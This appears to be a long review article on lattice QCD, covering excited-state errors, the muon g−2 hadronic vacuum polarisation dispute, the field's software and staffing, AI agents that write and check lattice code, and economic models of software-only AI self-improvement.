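Groups included these extra terms in their fits, but often with energies that didn't match the important states. The evidence came from the axial form factors, which extend g_A to collisions that transfer momentum to the nucleon. In QCD these form factors must satisfy an exact relation, and the lattice results violated it. The violation disappeared when researchers included states with a nucleon and a pion, so the earlier analyses had left out a real contribution.

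FLAG has since tightened its rating for excited states. A calculation now needs at least three values of τ, two of them above 1 fm, and no calculation can earn a star. The current averages for g_A are 1.263 ± 0.010 with four flavours and 1.265 ± 0.020 with three, close to the measured value of about 1.275. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had not known the measured value in advance. Excited states were still the largest source of error in *The Momentum Fraction, Helicity and Transversity Isovector Moments of Nucleons* (2026), a calculation of related properties.

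### Agreement between formulations

The strongest check within lattice QCD is to repeat a calculation with a different formulation of quarks. Each formulation has its own errors on a finite grid, but all should give the same result in the continuum limit, a property called universality. A mistaken extrapolation with one formulation is unlikely to produce the same wrong value with another. Aarts and colleagues compare lattice groups to the experiments at CERN that measure the same quantity with different detectors.

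Jansen illustrated the idea in 2008 with the Schwinger model, a much simpler theory with one dimension of space. Three formulations converged on the same particle mass as the spacing shrank, but the errors of a fourth were too large to tell whether it did too. He could not yet show the same for QCD because results for the pion's decay constant were too scattered. FLAG now averages four three-flavour calculations of that constant, including one with domain-wall quarks and one with improved Wilson quarks, and quotes 130.2 ± 0.8 MeV. Aoki and colleagues report that calculations meeting their criteria agree in almost all cases, although there are fewer independent results for B-meson decays.

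Repeating a calculation takes a great deal of computing time, and it still misses any error that all the groups share. Quenching was the extreme case, but smaller shared errors remain:

- **Related quarks.** BMW and the Fermilab, MILC and HPQCD collaborations all use staggered quarks for the HVP. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* therefore treats the errors caused by the extra quark copies as correlated.
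- **Noise.** Changing the formulation does not remove the exponential noise in nucleon correlators, so every group has to work at short times, where excited states matter.
- **Omitted physics.** *The Nucleon Axial Form Factor from Averaging Lattice QCD Results* (2026) combined several lattice results into an average about twice as precise as the individual ones. But it neglects electromagnetism and the up-down mass difference, which should matter at around the 1 per cent level, and averaging cannot reduce that error.

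Every calculation behind FLAG's separate masses for the up and down quarks ignores the electric charge of the sea quarks. Aoki and colleagues estimate that this omission could change the masses by about 3 per cent, roughly as much as the errors they quote. Much better accuracy will require simulations that include these charges, as BMW's did for the neutron-proton mass difference.

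## 2017 to 2026: the magnetic moment of the muon

Lattice physicists needed all of these checks for the magnetism of the muon, where their results contradicted an estimate based on decades of collision measurements. The muon is unstable and 207 times heavier than the electron. Both particles behave like tiny magnets, with a strength of

μ = g (q/2m) S

where q is the charge, m the mass and S the spin. Paul Dirac's theory of 1928 gives g = 2 exactly. Quantum field theory adds a little more, because a muon constantly emits and reabsorbs short-lived particles. Physicists quote the excess as the anomaly,

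a = (g − 2)/2

Julian Schwinger calculated the largest term in the anomaly in 1948. It is α/2π, or 0.001161, where α is the electromagnetic coupling of 1/137. The measured anomaly is 0.001166.

The small remainder is interesting because every kind of particle contributes to it, including any that nobody has discovered. In most theories, an unknown particle of mass M adds an amount proportional to m²/M², where m is the mass of the muon or electron, so the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to such a particle than the electron. This sensitivity outweighs the electron's main advantage, which is that physicists have measured its anomaly about a thousand times more precisely.

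### From Brookhaven to Fermilab

The experiments store muons in a ring-shaped magnet and compare two rotations. A muon's direction of travel turns as it circles the ring, and the magnetic field also turns its spin. If g were exactly 2, the two would turn together. Because g is slightly larger, the spin gets ahead by one full turn about every 29 laps. The rate at which it gains is

ω_a = a (q/m) B

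where B is the magnetic field, so the experiment measures a directly instead of finding it as a small difference between two large numbers.

*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measures this rate. Positive muons with a momentum of 3.1 GeV circulate in a ring of 7.1 metres radius. At this momentum, the electric fields that focus the beam have almost no effect on the spin. Each muon decays into a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the muon's spin. The number of energetic positrons that reach the 24 detectors therefore rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. Probes containing protons, whose spins turn at a known rate, measure the magnetic field.

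The ring came from an earlier experiment at Brookhaven, which ended in 2001 and measured the anomaly to 540 parts per billion (ppb). Brookhaven's value was higher than theory predicted, and the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the theory improved. Fermilab's first result, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's, and their combined value was 4.2 standard deviations above the prediction. The discrepancy looked like possible evidence of new particles or forces.

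By the end, Fermilab had stored about 21 times as many muons as Brookhaven. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give a combined value for both experiments of

a = 0.001165920715 ± 0.000000000145

which is an error of 124 ppb. The experimenters had to look for hidden errors too. While preparing the last analysis they found three effects that they had treated wrongly, one of them through a sign error. Correcting these moved their previous result, which had an error of about 200 ppb, by 98 ppb. They made the corrections before they unblinded the new data.

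### A small contribution with most of the error

The table gives the predicted contributions to the anomaly from *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, known as the 2025 White Paper. The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, founded in 2017 to agree on one reference prediction, published the paper. The table and all values below it are in units of 10⁻¹⁰.

| Contribution | Value | Error |
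|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 11,658,471.88 | 0.02 |
| Weak force | 15.44 | 0.04 |
| HVP, all orders | 704.5 | 6.1 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 11.55 | 0.99 |
| Predicted total | 11,659,203.3 | 6.2 |
| Measured | 11,659,207.15 | 1.45 |

Electromagnetism supplies nearly all of the anomaly, and a series in powers of 1/137 gives that part with extreme accuracy. Hadronic vacuum polarisation (HVP) supplies only 0.006 per cent of the anomaly but accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance in the prediction. It arises when the muon emits a photon that briefly turns into quarks and gluons before the muon reabsorbs it. This happens mostly at low energies, where the strong coupling is too large for a similar series to work. Light-by-light scattering, in which the quarks and gluons connect to several photons at once, contributes much less to the anomaly.

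"HVP" can mean either the leading-order part or the total. The leading-order part, in which a single photon is interrupted once, is 713.2 ± 6.1. Diagrams with one more photon, lepton loop or hadronic loop contribute −9.96 ± 0.13, and the next order contributes 1.24 ± 0.01, for the total of 704.5 in the table. From here on, "HVP" means the leading-order part unless stated otherwise, because the lattice calculations and the dispute over collision data mainly concern that part.

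To match the experiment's error of 1.45, theorists would need to know the HVP to about 0.2 per cent. The 2008 calculations of light-hadron masses had errors at least ten times that large for most particles.

### The HVP from collision data

For decades the standard method used measurements instead of QCD. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they can form a photon that turns into hadrons permanently. General principles of quantum theory relate the rate of this process to the effect of hadrons that appear only briefly. The result is a dispersion integral,

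a_HVP = (αm_μ/3π)² ∫ ds K̂(s) R(s)/s²

Here m_μ is the muon mass, s is the square of the collision energy, K̂ is a known function that varies slowly, and R(s) is the measured rate of hadron production relative to muon-pair production. Doubling the collision energy reduces the factor 1/s² sixteenfold, so low energies contribute most. Collisions that produce just two pions contribute by far the most, mainly at energies near the rho meson's mass of 775 MeV.

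Estimates of this kind, called data-driven, reached a quoted precision of about 0.6 per cent, far better than any lattice result of the time. The Theory Initiative's first White Paper, published in 2020, relied on them and gave 693.1 ± 4.0. A precise estimate requires accurate measurements of every important type of collision. For collisions that produce two pions, the 2025 White Paper sets a goal of better than 0.2 per cent precision.

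### The HVP from a lattice

On a lattice the program can imitate the photon directly. It creates a quark and an antiquark at time zero, as a photon would, and removes them at a later time t. The correlator is

C(t) = ⅓ Σ ∫ d³x ⟨J(x, t) J(0)⟩

where J is the electric current of the quarks and the sum runs over the three directions in space. Each flavour counts in proportion to its charge, 2/3 for up and charm and −1/3 for down and strange. The HVP is then

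a_HVP = α² ∫₀^∞ dt K(t) C(t)

Here t is the imaginary time of the simulation, and the kernel K(t) is a known function that depends on the muon's mass. The kernel grows as t⁴ at small t and as t² at large t, while the correlator shrinks.

The only measured inputs are the few that fix the lattice spacing and the quark masses. However, the integral covers all times, and each range has its own difficulty. At short times the quark-antiquark pair spans only a few grid points, so the error from the lattice spacing is complicated. At long times the growing kernel multiplies a correlator that is mostly noise, and the finite size of the box can affect the pions that the pair turns into.

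The two integrals describe the same physics. A hadronic state of energy E adds a term proportional to exp(−Et) to the correlator, so a measured R(s) determines C(t) at every time t. If the simulations and the measurements are both right, they must agree at each t as well as in the total.

### BMW in 2017 and 2020

BMW's 2017 calculation had an error of nearly 19, or 2.6 per cent, which was too large to favour either the data-driven estimate or the experiment. Most of this error came from using a 6 fm box. The group later simulated an 11 fm box at a single lattice spacing of 0.112 fm, making the leading finite-size effect about 30 times smaller. The larger box and the other improvements that Stokes and colleagues list, such as more samples, exact treatment of the low modes and the use of the Omega mass as an input, reduced the total error by a factor of 3.4, to about 5.5.

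*Leading hadronic contribution to the muon magnetic moment from lattice QCD* (2020) reported a value of about 707.5, which was further above the data-driven value than BMW had expected. The lattice value brought the predicted anomaly close to the measured one. This removed most of the evidence for new particles but created a conflict between the lattice value and the one derived from collision data.

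The conflict was still weak. The difference of 14.4, with a combined error of 6.8, was about two standard deviations, and the lattice value came from one group using staggered quarks. For several years, no other group could check the whole integral at that precision.

### Checking a third of the integral

The RBC and UKQCD collaborations had already proposed a way to make a partial check. In 2018 they split the integral into time windows, which other groups could calculate separately. The intermediate window multiplies the kernel by

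W(t) = ½ tanh[(t − 0.4 fm)/0.15 fm] − ½ tanh[(t − 1.0 fm)/0.15 fm]

This function is close to 1 between 0.4 and 1.0 fm and falls smoothly to zero on either side. Times are in femtometres because lattice physicists measure time as the distance light travels. The smooth edges avoid the extra discretisation errors that a sharp cut between two grid points would cause.

The intermediate window contains about a third of the HVP but avoids the largest errors, which occur at short and long times. The noise is low, the finite box size has little effect, and the results approach the continuum limit in a simple way. Other groups could therefore test BMW's value without an 11 fm box or BMW's statistics. The same window can be applied to the collision data by converting the weight in time into a weight in energy.

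By 2023, groups using twisted mass, improved Wilson, domain-wall and other quarks had published values for the light-quark part of this window, which makes up most of it, and their results agreed with BMW's. BMW's latest value, 206.9 ± 0.5, is within one standard deviation of all eight earlier lattice results but 4.3 standard deviations above a data-driven estimate. Lattice and data-driven values had disagreed only weakly on the total, but they disagreed strongly on the window, which is about a third of it. The agreement between lattice results using different kinds of quarks also made a mistake peculiar to staggered quarks an unlikely explanation. The window results could not confirm the long-time part, where noise and the finite size of the box matter most.

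### The experiments disagree with one another

The data-driven estimate combined results from several experiments, and the two most precise had never agreed well. KLOE, at a collider in Frascati, Italy, measured fewer pion pairs near the rho peak than BaBar, in California. The 2020 White Paper increased its stated uncertainty to allow for this.

In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk, Russia, reported a higher rate than either. It had recorded 34 million pairs of pions at energies below 1 GeV, about ten times as many as most earlier experiments. It counted them in three independent ways, using the particles' momenta, the energy they left in the detector and their angles, and the counts agreed to within 0.2 per cent. The Theory Initiative appointed a panel of experts to question the group in a series of seminars, and the panel found no mistake.

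The decay of the tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, offers another route. A tau can decay into a neutrino and two pions, and theorists can convert the rate of this decay into the rate at which electron-positron collisions produce two pions. The conversion needs corrections because one of the tau's two pions is neutral, whereas both pions from a collision are charged.

*Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) compares its lattice value for the full intermediate window, 236.3 ± 0.6, with estimates that each use two-pion data from a single source.

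| Source of two-pion data | Distance from the lattice value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| KLOE | 6.2 |
| BaBar | 3.5 |
| Tau decays | 2.7 |
| CMD-3 | 1.3 |

The lattice agrees with CMD-3, the newest collision experiment, and strongly disagrees with KLOE. CMD-3 and KLOE cannot both be right, so the conflict is not only between lattice and experiment. The agreement with CMD-3 does not prove that the older experiments were wrong, and the 2025 White Paper found no scientific grounds for discarding any of them.

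In *Comparison of the hadronic vacuum polarization*, Allen, Boito and colleagues (2026) traced the disagreement to collisions that produce two pions near the rho peak, but its cause is still unknown. They calculated the HVP from tau decays, combining data from three experiments, and found generally good agreement with lattice results in all three time windows. This supports the lattice value because the tau data do not depend on the disputed collisions. However, they also found a significant, unexplained difference between tau and collision data for one combination of four pions.

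Boccaletti and colleagues think that the treatment of extra photons may explain some of the differences between the measurements. KLOE and BaBar kept their beams at a fixed energy and used events in which the electron or positron emits a photon before colliding, which lowers the energy of the collision. To extract the rate for two pions, they need to know how often further photons appear, and they get part of that information from simulation. These corrections are unlikely to explain all the differences, because CMD-3 and its predecessor CMD-2 also disagree, and both varied the beam energy instead.

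Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) describes this as a new puzzle replacing the old one, since the earlier calculations still seem valid. Aguillard and colleagues write in their final report that physicists must resolve the tension before they can firmly compare theory with experiment.

### Confirmation and a new reference value

Mainz and RBC/UKQCD completed calculations of the whole HVP in 2024. Both confirmed the high value, with larger errors than BMW's latest result. Mainz uses improved Wilson quarks and RBC/UKQCD uses domain-wall quarks, so with BMW's, three quark formulations now supported the high value.

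In its 2025 White Paper, the Theory Initiative switched to a lattice average for the leading-order HVP, 713.2 ± 6.1. It gave no data-driven value because the experimental results disagreed too much to combine. The new value is 20.1 higher than the 2020 value, a difference of five times the error quoted in 2020. That error included an allowance for the disagreement between KLOE and BaBar, but it could not cover a result outside the range of both.

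With the new value, the measured anomaly exceeds the prediction by only 3.8 ± 6.3. Replacing 713.2 with the 2020 value would widen the gap to about 24, more than five standard deviations, so nearly all of the apparent evidence for new physics depended on the choice of HVP value. The HVP error in the reference prediction has also risen from 4.0 to 6.1, so comparing the prediction with experiment can no longer reveal an effect as small as the old error suggested.

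### The most precise result is a hybrid

BMW's third calculation, with the DMZ group of specialists in collision data, gives 715.1 ± 3.4. It first appeared in 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026. The largest error in the 2020 calculation came from the continuum extrapolation, mainly because the extra copies of staggered quarks distort the correlator at long times. The collaboration therefore added a grid with a spacing of 0.048 fm. The finest had previously been 0.064 fm, and the change almost halved the leading discretisation error. The new grid has 128³×192 points, twelve times as many as a typical grid today, and needed nearly as much computing as the whole 2020 calculation.

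The group also extrapolated four time windows separately, so that the complicated behaviour at short times did not affect the longer-time fits. It replaced the Omega mass with the pion's decay rate as the main input for the lattice spacing, because states containing a kaon and a Xi could have contaminated the Omega's correlator. The two inputs gave consistent results.

For times beyond 2.8 fm, the group used data from BaBar, KLOE, CMD-3 and tau decays instead of its simulations. This tail makes up less than 5 per cent of the HVP, but on a lattice it contributes a large share of the error because of noise and the finite box. The collision data are most reliable in this region because long times correspond to low energies, well below the rho peak, where the experiments agree.

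Using measured data for the tail halved the correction for the finite box and reduced its uncertainty about threefold. For the light-quark part of the HVP, the new simulations lowered the error by 37 per cent and the measured tail by a further 22 per cent. Overall, the error fell 1.6-fold from 2020, more than it would have with computing alone.

The calculation again uses data from disputed experiments. To test how much this matters, Boccaletti and colleagues left out the experiments with the most extreme results, and this changed the total by a tenth of the quoted error. The lattice results also agree with the measured tail between 2.8 and 3.5 fm, but this is a weaker check because the lattice errors there are larger than those of the data.

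Davies, Kronfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of a hybrid approach to the hadronic vacuum polarisation contribution*, proposed another test. If the simulations and the data are both right, the total should not depend on the time at which the calculation switches between them. They varied that time using other lattice results and obtained a total consistent with BMW/DMZ's.

Combining the hybrid value with the other contributions in the 2025 White Paper gives a predicted anomaly of 11,659,205.2 ± 3.6, within half a standard deviation of the measured value. The analysis was blind, so the collaboration could not have adjusted its result to match Fermilab's.

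### Results from 2026

Alexandrou and colleagues have added ETMC's value, 714.9 ± 8.1, from twisted mass quarks. It is 2.4 standard deviations above the 2020 White Paper's value. ETMC's value includes the correction that the group took from the 2025 White Paper, so it is not a fully independent check, but the group is calculating its own correction.

| Estimate of the leading-order HVP | Value | Method |
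|---|---|---|
| 2020 White Paper | 693.1 ± 4.0 | Collision data |
| BMW, 2020 | 707.5 ± 5.5 | Lattice |
| 2025 White Paper | 713.2 ± 6.1 | Lattice average |
| BMW/DMZ, 2024 | 715.1 ± 3.4 | Lattice, with a measured tail |
| Miramontes and colleagues, 2026 | 710.0 ± 14.5 | Equations solved without sampling |
| ETMC, 2026 | 714.9 ± 8.1 | Lattice |

The fifth row comes from *Hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to a_μ from functional methods* (Miramontes, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), which solves approximate equations for quarks in continuous space-time, without a grid or random sampling. The method shares none of the lattice's technical errors, but its own error is too large to decide the matter, since the result is also compatible with the 2020 White Paper.

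The 2025 White Paper still used collision data for the next-to-leading-order HVP, so its prediction combined two methods that give different results. A Mainz-led team has since calculated this term on the lattice in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026), obtaining −10.16 ± 0.06. This is the first lattice value with an error below 1 per cent. The only earlier lattice calculation had an error of 13 per cent.

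In this calculation, diagrams with an extra photon or muon loop have the opposite overall sign to those with an electron loop. Their kernels cancel exactly at about 3.6 fm, so the noisy long-time region matters less than it does at leading order. The result is 1.4 standard deviations below the White Paper's −9.96 ± 0.13 and 4.6 below a data-driven estimate from before CMD-3. It changes the predicted anomaly by only 0.2, but it conflicts with the older collision data as the leading-order term does. This is expected because the group uses the same kind of correlator for both.

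### The precision still missing

Experiment gave lattice groups a number to compare with and a reason to seek such high precision. The Theory Initiative aims to match the precision of Fermilab's final result, but the 2025 prediction is still 4.3 times less precise than the measurement. Even the hybrid result would need an error 2.3 times smaller to reach that target.

More configurations alone would not make the hybrid as precise as the experiment. The hybrid's statistical error is 2.5 and its systematic error is 2.3. Tripling the number of independent samples would reduce the statistical error to about 1.45, matching the experiment's error, but the systematic error alone would still be larger.

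New measurements may help sooner. The Belle II experiment in Japan is analysing its own two-pion data, and its published rate for three pions is 2.5 standard deviations above BaBar's. Physicists at CERN are preparing MUonE, which would determine the HVP from the scattering of muons off electrons, without using the disputed collision data. An experiment at J-PARC, also in Japan, aims to check the measured anomaly by a different method, at first to about 400 ppb.

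## People, code and AI agents as limits on the pace

More computing can shrink the remaining error in the muon calculation only if there are people who can write solvers, move them to unfamiliar hardware and judge whether an analysis is sound. In 2022 the *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Topical Group on Lattice Gauge Theory* warned that extra computing alone would not meet the field's goals for the next decade. It called for more permanent posts so that long projects do not lose the people who run them.

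### Keeping the code running

Lattice groups rely on a handful of large program suites. Aarts and colleagues name eight, including Chroma, Grid, QUDA and tmLQCD, and small groups of physicists maintain them. According to Boyle and colleagues, such programs run to up to 200,000 lines and stay in use for at least ten years, yet have no secure arrangement for development and support.

Moving a program to a new type of machine takes several years, so the work has to start long before the machine arrives. In 2022 American groups had to prepare for three types at once, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each had its own way of programming a GPU. The developers of QUDA and Grid rewrote their libraries to work with all three. Small projects cannot justify that effort, and the Snowmass report recommends keeping conventional processors available for them because these processors take less labour to program.

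Lattice programs still need work after they have been moved. They use the newest features of compilers, and Aarts and colleagues report that small software updates at computing centres regularly stop the programs from compiling or make them crash.

This programming work can speed up simulations as much as a new machine does. In tmLQCD, multigrid made simulations at physical quark masses ten times faster, and moving the solves and force calculations to GPUs cut the node-hours by another factor of ten. Other physicists had shown years earlier that both methods worked for lattice QCD, but tmLQCD users did not benefit until someone added them to the program.

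This work requires people who understand numerical algorithms, hardware and software engineering, a combination that companies also want. Boyle and colleagues propose five-year tenure-track posts shared between national laboratories and universities, partly because theoretical particle physics has been slow to recognise computing as research. Aarts and colleagues want stable careers for research software engineers, and point to a Swiss programme in which universities and the national supercomputing centre develop software together. These documents argue for public money, so both groups had reason to stress the shortage of such people.

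Conventional software can save some of the labour. Hybrid Monte Carlo needs a routine to calculate the force on each link, which programmers used to derive and write separately for every formulation of quarks. In *Lattice Gauge Theory via LLVM-Level Automatic Differentiation*, Nagai, Ohno and Tomiya (2026) generated this routine automatically from the code for the action. For Wilson quarks, the generated routine ran about as fast as a handwritten one.

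### Sharing machines and configurations

A well-funded group in particle theory typically has one professor, one postdoctoral researcher and a few students. Lattice physicists in the United States found such groups too small to keep up with hardware and software that went out of date every few years. They formed the USQCD organisation to do this together, while each group chose its own physics (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, 2026). USQCD represents them to laboratories and funding agencies, and allocates time on clusters reserved for lattice work. European groups recently set up a similar body, EuroLFT.

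Research groups receive time on the largest machines in separate awards. Aarts and colleagues acknowledge five awards from Europe's supercomputing programme, including 462,000 node-hours on Leonardo. They also list ten large collaborations with European members, which coordinate ensemble production across several computing centres.

Ensembles take so much computing that groups have good reason to share them. For domain-wall quarks, Boyle and colleagues estimate that generating a 96³×192 ensemble takes 120 hours on a machine sustaining one exaflops. A machine with a peak speed of one exaflops, running at a tenth of that peak, would be fully occupied for 50 days. Other groups can use the ensemble for new measurements for more than a decade.

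The International Lattice Data Grid lets users search a catalogue for ensembles with the properties they need and download the configurations. Its founders announced it in 2002 and presented a standard format for describing ensembles in 2004, according to *Reproducibility and Open Science in Lattice Quantum Field Theory* (2025). *International Lattice Data Grid 2.0* (2025) describes it as a federation of five regional grids, in Australia, Japan, continental Europe, Britain and the United States.

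By 2008 American groups had published about 11,000 configurations in 16 ensembles, according to *Continuing Progress on a Lattice QCD Software Infrastructure* (Joó 2008). *Status and perspectives of ILDG* (Schmidt 2026) reports that the whole International Lattice Data Grid now holds about 350,000 configurations in 400 ensembles. Most of the data are old, and only about 100 people are registered. Until a recent overhaul, users needed a special digital certificate, which kept some of them away. They can now log in through their own institutions, and groups can keep new data private for a limited time. Several collaborations plan large uploads, but Schmidt warns that the grid needs lasting funding and staff.

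The grid mainly stores gluon configurations. It has no common store of quark propagators, so one group may repeat Dirac solves that another has done.

### From first run to publication

Generating an ensemble can take years. Joó shows that the output of one staggered-quark run between late 2006 and early 2008 rose sharply once a Blue Gene/P became available. Gottlieb's collaboration was still working in 2021 on an ensemble it had started in 2014.

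BMW's muon results of 2020 and 2024 show roughly how long a flagship calculation takes. The new simulations and analysis for the 2024 result took up to about four years, and publication in *Nature* took about two more. Counting from the first run would give a longer time, because the group already had ensembles at six of the seven lattice spacings in 2020.

### An agent that writes measurement programs

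AI agents can now do part of this work. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that turns a request in ordinary language, such as one for a pion correlator with a given source, into a program that runs on a supercomputer.

1. A language model writes a plan that lists the particles, propagators and output. A second model criticises the plan, and a physicist can review it.
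2. The agent writes the program for PyQUDA, a Python interface to the QUDA library, guided by notes from experts.
3. For the contractions, which pair each quark created with one removed, it calls a conventional program instead of working out the formula itself. One wrong sign or index here would give a program that runs normally but measures the wrong quantity.
4. Automatic checks and a test run catch routine mistakes, which the agent corrects.

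The group compared the agent's programs with programs experts had written for the same 70 tasks. A two-point function is a correlator used to find masses. A three-point function adds a force that acts on the hadron along the way, as in calculations of the nucleon's axial charge.

| Quantity | Tasks | Matched expert code | Expert's time | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson loops | 12 | 12 | 1 hour | 3.5 minutes |
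| Two-point functions, quarks at one point | 20 | 20 | 2 hours | 4.0 minutes |
| Two-point functions, quarks apart | 10 | 8 | 4 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Meson three-point functions | 13 | 13 | 4 hours | 6.2 minutes |
| Baryon three-point functions | 15 | 10 | 8 hours | 10.9 minutes |

Of the 70 programs, 63 matched the experts' numbers to about twelve decimal places, and three more differed only by an overall sign. The other four, all for baryon three-point functions, ran without error but gave wrong numbers. The experts' times are round figures that look like estimates, so the speed-ups of 17 to 54 times are approximate.

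The four failures had passed every automatic check, and the group found them only because experts had already written correct programs, which don't exist for a new quantity. A physicist who relied on the agent for baryon three-point functions would have got wrong results in more than a quarter of these cases, so Gao and colleagues still consider human review essential for new kinds of calculation.

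The results also depend on the language model. The main test used GPT-5.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent matched 56 tasks and failed on 11, partly because the model assigned the wrong quark flavours. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had PyQUDA's documentation but not the experts' notes or the contraction tool, and it produced no working program for the 20 simplest two-point functions. A specialist can get much more out of Claude Code. Grebe used it to write the qc solver library.

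### Agents that analyse the data

The judgements in an analysis are harder to automate than coding, because the choice of fit can change the answer. *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD* (Tan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete analysis of this kind by an agent called PhysMaster. The Collins–Soper kernel relates measurements, made at different energies, of quarks' sideways motion inside a hadron. PhysMaster chose the fit ranges, renormalised the data, replaced the noisy tail with a fitted curve and extrapolated to infinite momentum. The analysis took hours instead of months, and its result agreed with earlier lattice calculations.

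That agreement is weaker evidence than a blind analysis would provide, because the agent's library included the published results from the same data and the agent compared its answer with them. The result is steadier at large distances partly because the agent assumed a particular formula there, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a source of model dependence. PhysMaster started from existing correlators, so it did not reduce the computing needed to produce them.

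*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. The agent calculates how quarks share the momentum of a fast-moving hadron. Conventional programs do all the arithmetic, and the model makes only limited choices, such as which times to include in a fit or how many excited states to allow for. The agent records each choice so that a physicist can inspect it. It reproduced four published analyses of pions and kaons, but these too had known answers.

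He and colleagues argue that such agents are limited more by poor access to working knowledge than by weak reasoning. Much of what experts know about these analyses is in collaborations' internal code, and papers only summarize it, so general models see little of it in training. Claude Code's failure without expert notes is consistent with this. As of October 2026, *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) still described a comprehensive agent framework for lattice gauge theory as largely undeveloped.

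### Calculations with built-in checks

Agents have done better where a wrong answer is easy to detect. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, Lundstrum (2026) used Claude to calculate factors that convert lattice results to the definitions standard elsewhere in particle physics. These factors can limit a result as much as computing power does, and they did so in early calculations of the strange quark's mass.

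Lundstrum divided each calculation into short steps, tested each step separately and had Claude use established algebra programs wherever possible. The complete answer then had to pass several general tests. For example, certain infinite terms must not depend on the choice of gauge, an arbitrary convention in the calculation.

In the first calculation, every general test exposed a mistake. Claude made few algebraic errors, but it made wrong assumptions when the instructions were incomplete. For example, it used four-dimensional rules in one step and rules for a variable number of dimensions in another. After Lundstrum corrected the mistakes, the result agreed at the first comparison with one from a collaborator who had not used Claude. After a second, harder calculation, a new agent did a third in a few hours, including the checks, by reusing the instructions and code from the first.

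Measurement programs have fewer tests of this kind. One, an exact relation between form factors, has already exposed excited states that calculations of the nucleon's structure had missed. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* suggests checking agents' work against such relations and the theory's symmetries.

### How much faster a project could go

Gao and colleagues say that their agent reduces the work of writing a program but leaves the algorithms unchanged. Solver cost, ensemble size and statistics still govern production. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect on a whole project. If a fraction p of the time goes into a task that becomes s times faster, the project becomes faster by a factor of

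S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If coding took 30 per cent of a project's time, an illustrative figure, eliminating it would make the project 1/0.7, or 1.43, times faster. Speeding up coding 17-fold, the smallest speed-up in the LQCDMaster tests, would already make the project 1.39 times faster, so a perfect coding agent would add little more.

Writing measurement programs probably takes much less than 30 per cent of the time in a large project. Fifty programs at eight hours each would take one person ten working weeks, about 5 per cent of a four-year project, so removing that work would make the project about 1.05 times faster. To save much more time, AI agents would also have to take over solver development, porting and analysis. If all the human work took half the project's time, removing it would make the project at most twice as fast.

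The formula assumes that each task starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, a group can write measurement programs while it is still generating ensembles, so faster coding may not produce the final result any sooner. It would still free researchers to work on something else.

### What cheap coding could change

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed project, but easier coding could also change which projects physicists attempt. Gao and colleagues argue that the field has an "exploration bias", in which groups choose conventional quantities because unusual ones take too much programming for an uncertain return.

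Gao and colleagues' main example concerns a meson whose quark and antiquark are some distance apart, joined by a chain of gluon links. Earlier calculations usually ran the chain along one axis of the grid. Physicists supplied the idea, and an AI agent wrote a program for a diagonal chain within minutes. Its results agreed with those of an independently written program. Gao and colleagues believe this was the first calculation with a diagonal chain, although standard methods had long been sufficient for it.

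The agent also wrote programs for small nuclei, where the number of contractions rises from 2 for a proton to 36 for a deuteron and 2,880 for a triton (three nucleons). With an agent doing this, writing the program is no longer the main difficulty, but the exponential noise in nuclear correlators remains.

Better algorithms would speed up a project more than faster coding alone, because they reduce the computing time that limits the overall gain under Amdahl's law. If coding took no time and a new algorithm halved the other 70 per cent, the project would go 2.9 times faster. Boyle and colleagues estimate that algorithms have sped up lattice calculations at about the rate of Moore's law for nearly forty years, so even a modest increase in that rate would compound over time.

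Faster coding is likely to help some algorithms more than others. Programmers can compare two Dirac solvers on a single configuration in minutes, so an agent could try many variants. Testing whether a new sampling method prevents topological freezing requires long runs on fine grids, which faster programming does not shorten.

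## What the record implies for AI research done only in software

Faster coding can shorten a lattice project only by a limited amount, because the simulations still have to run. AI research may face the same limit on a larger scale. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, a company could soon have thousands of these systems, but it could not multiply its chips as quickly. In a software-only research loop, AI systems improve AI through better algorithms while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether progress in such a loop would speed up or stall.

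*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can produce it without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because automated researchers might still run short of compute for their experiments.

### Research as a production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

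dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing used for research, L is research labour and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems.

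The production function F combines the two inputs:

F = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ is the importance of computing relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps F however much labour is added.

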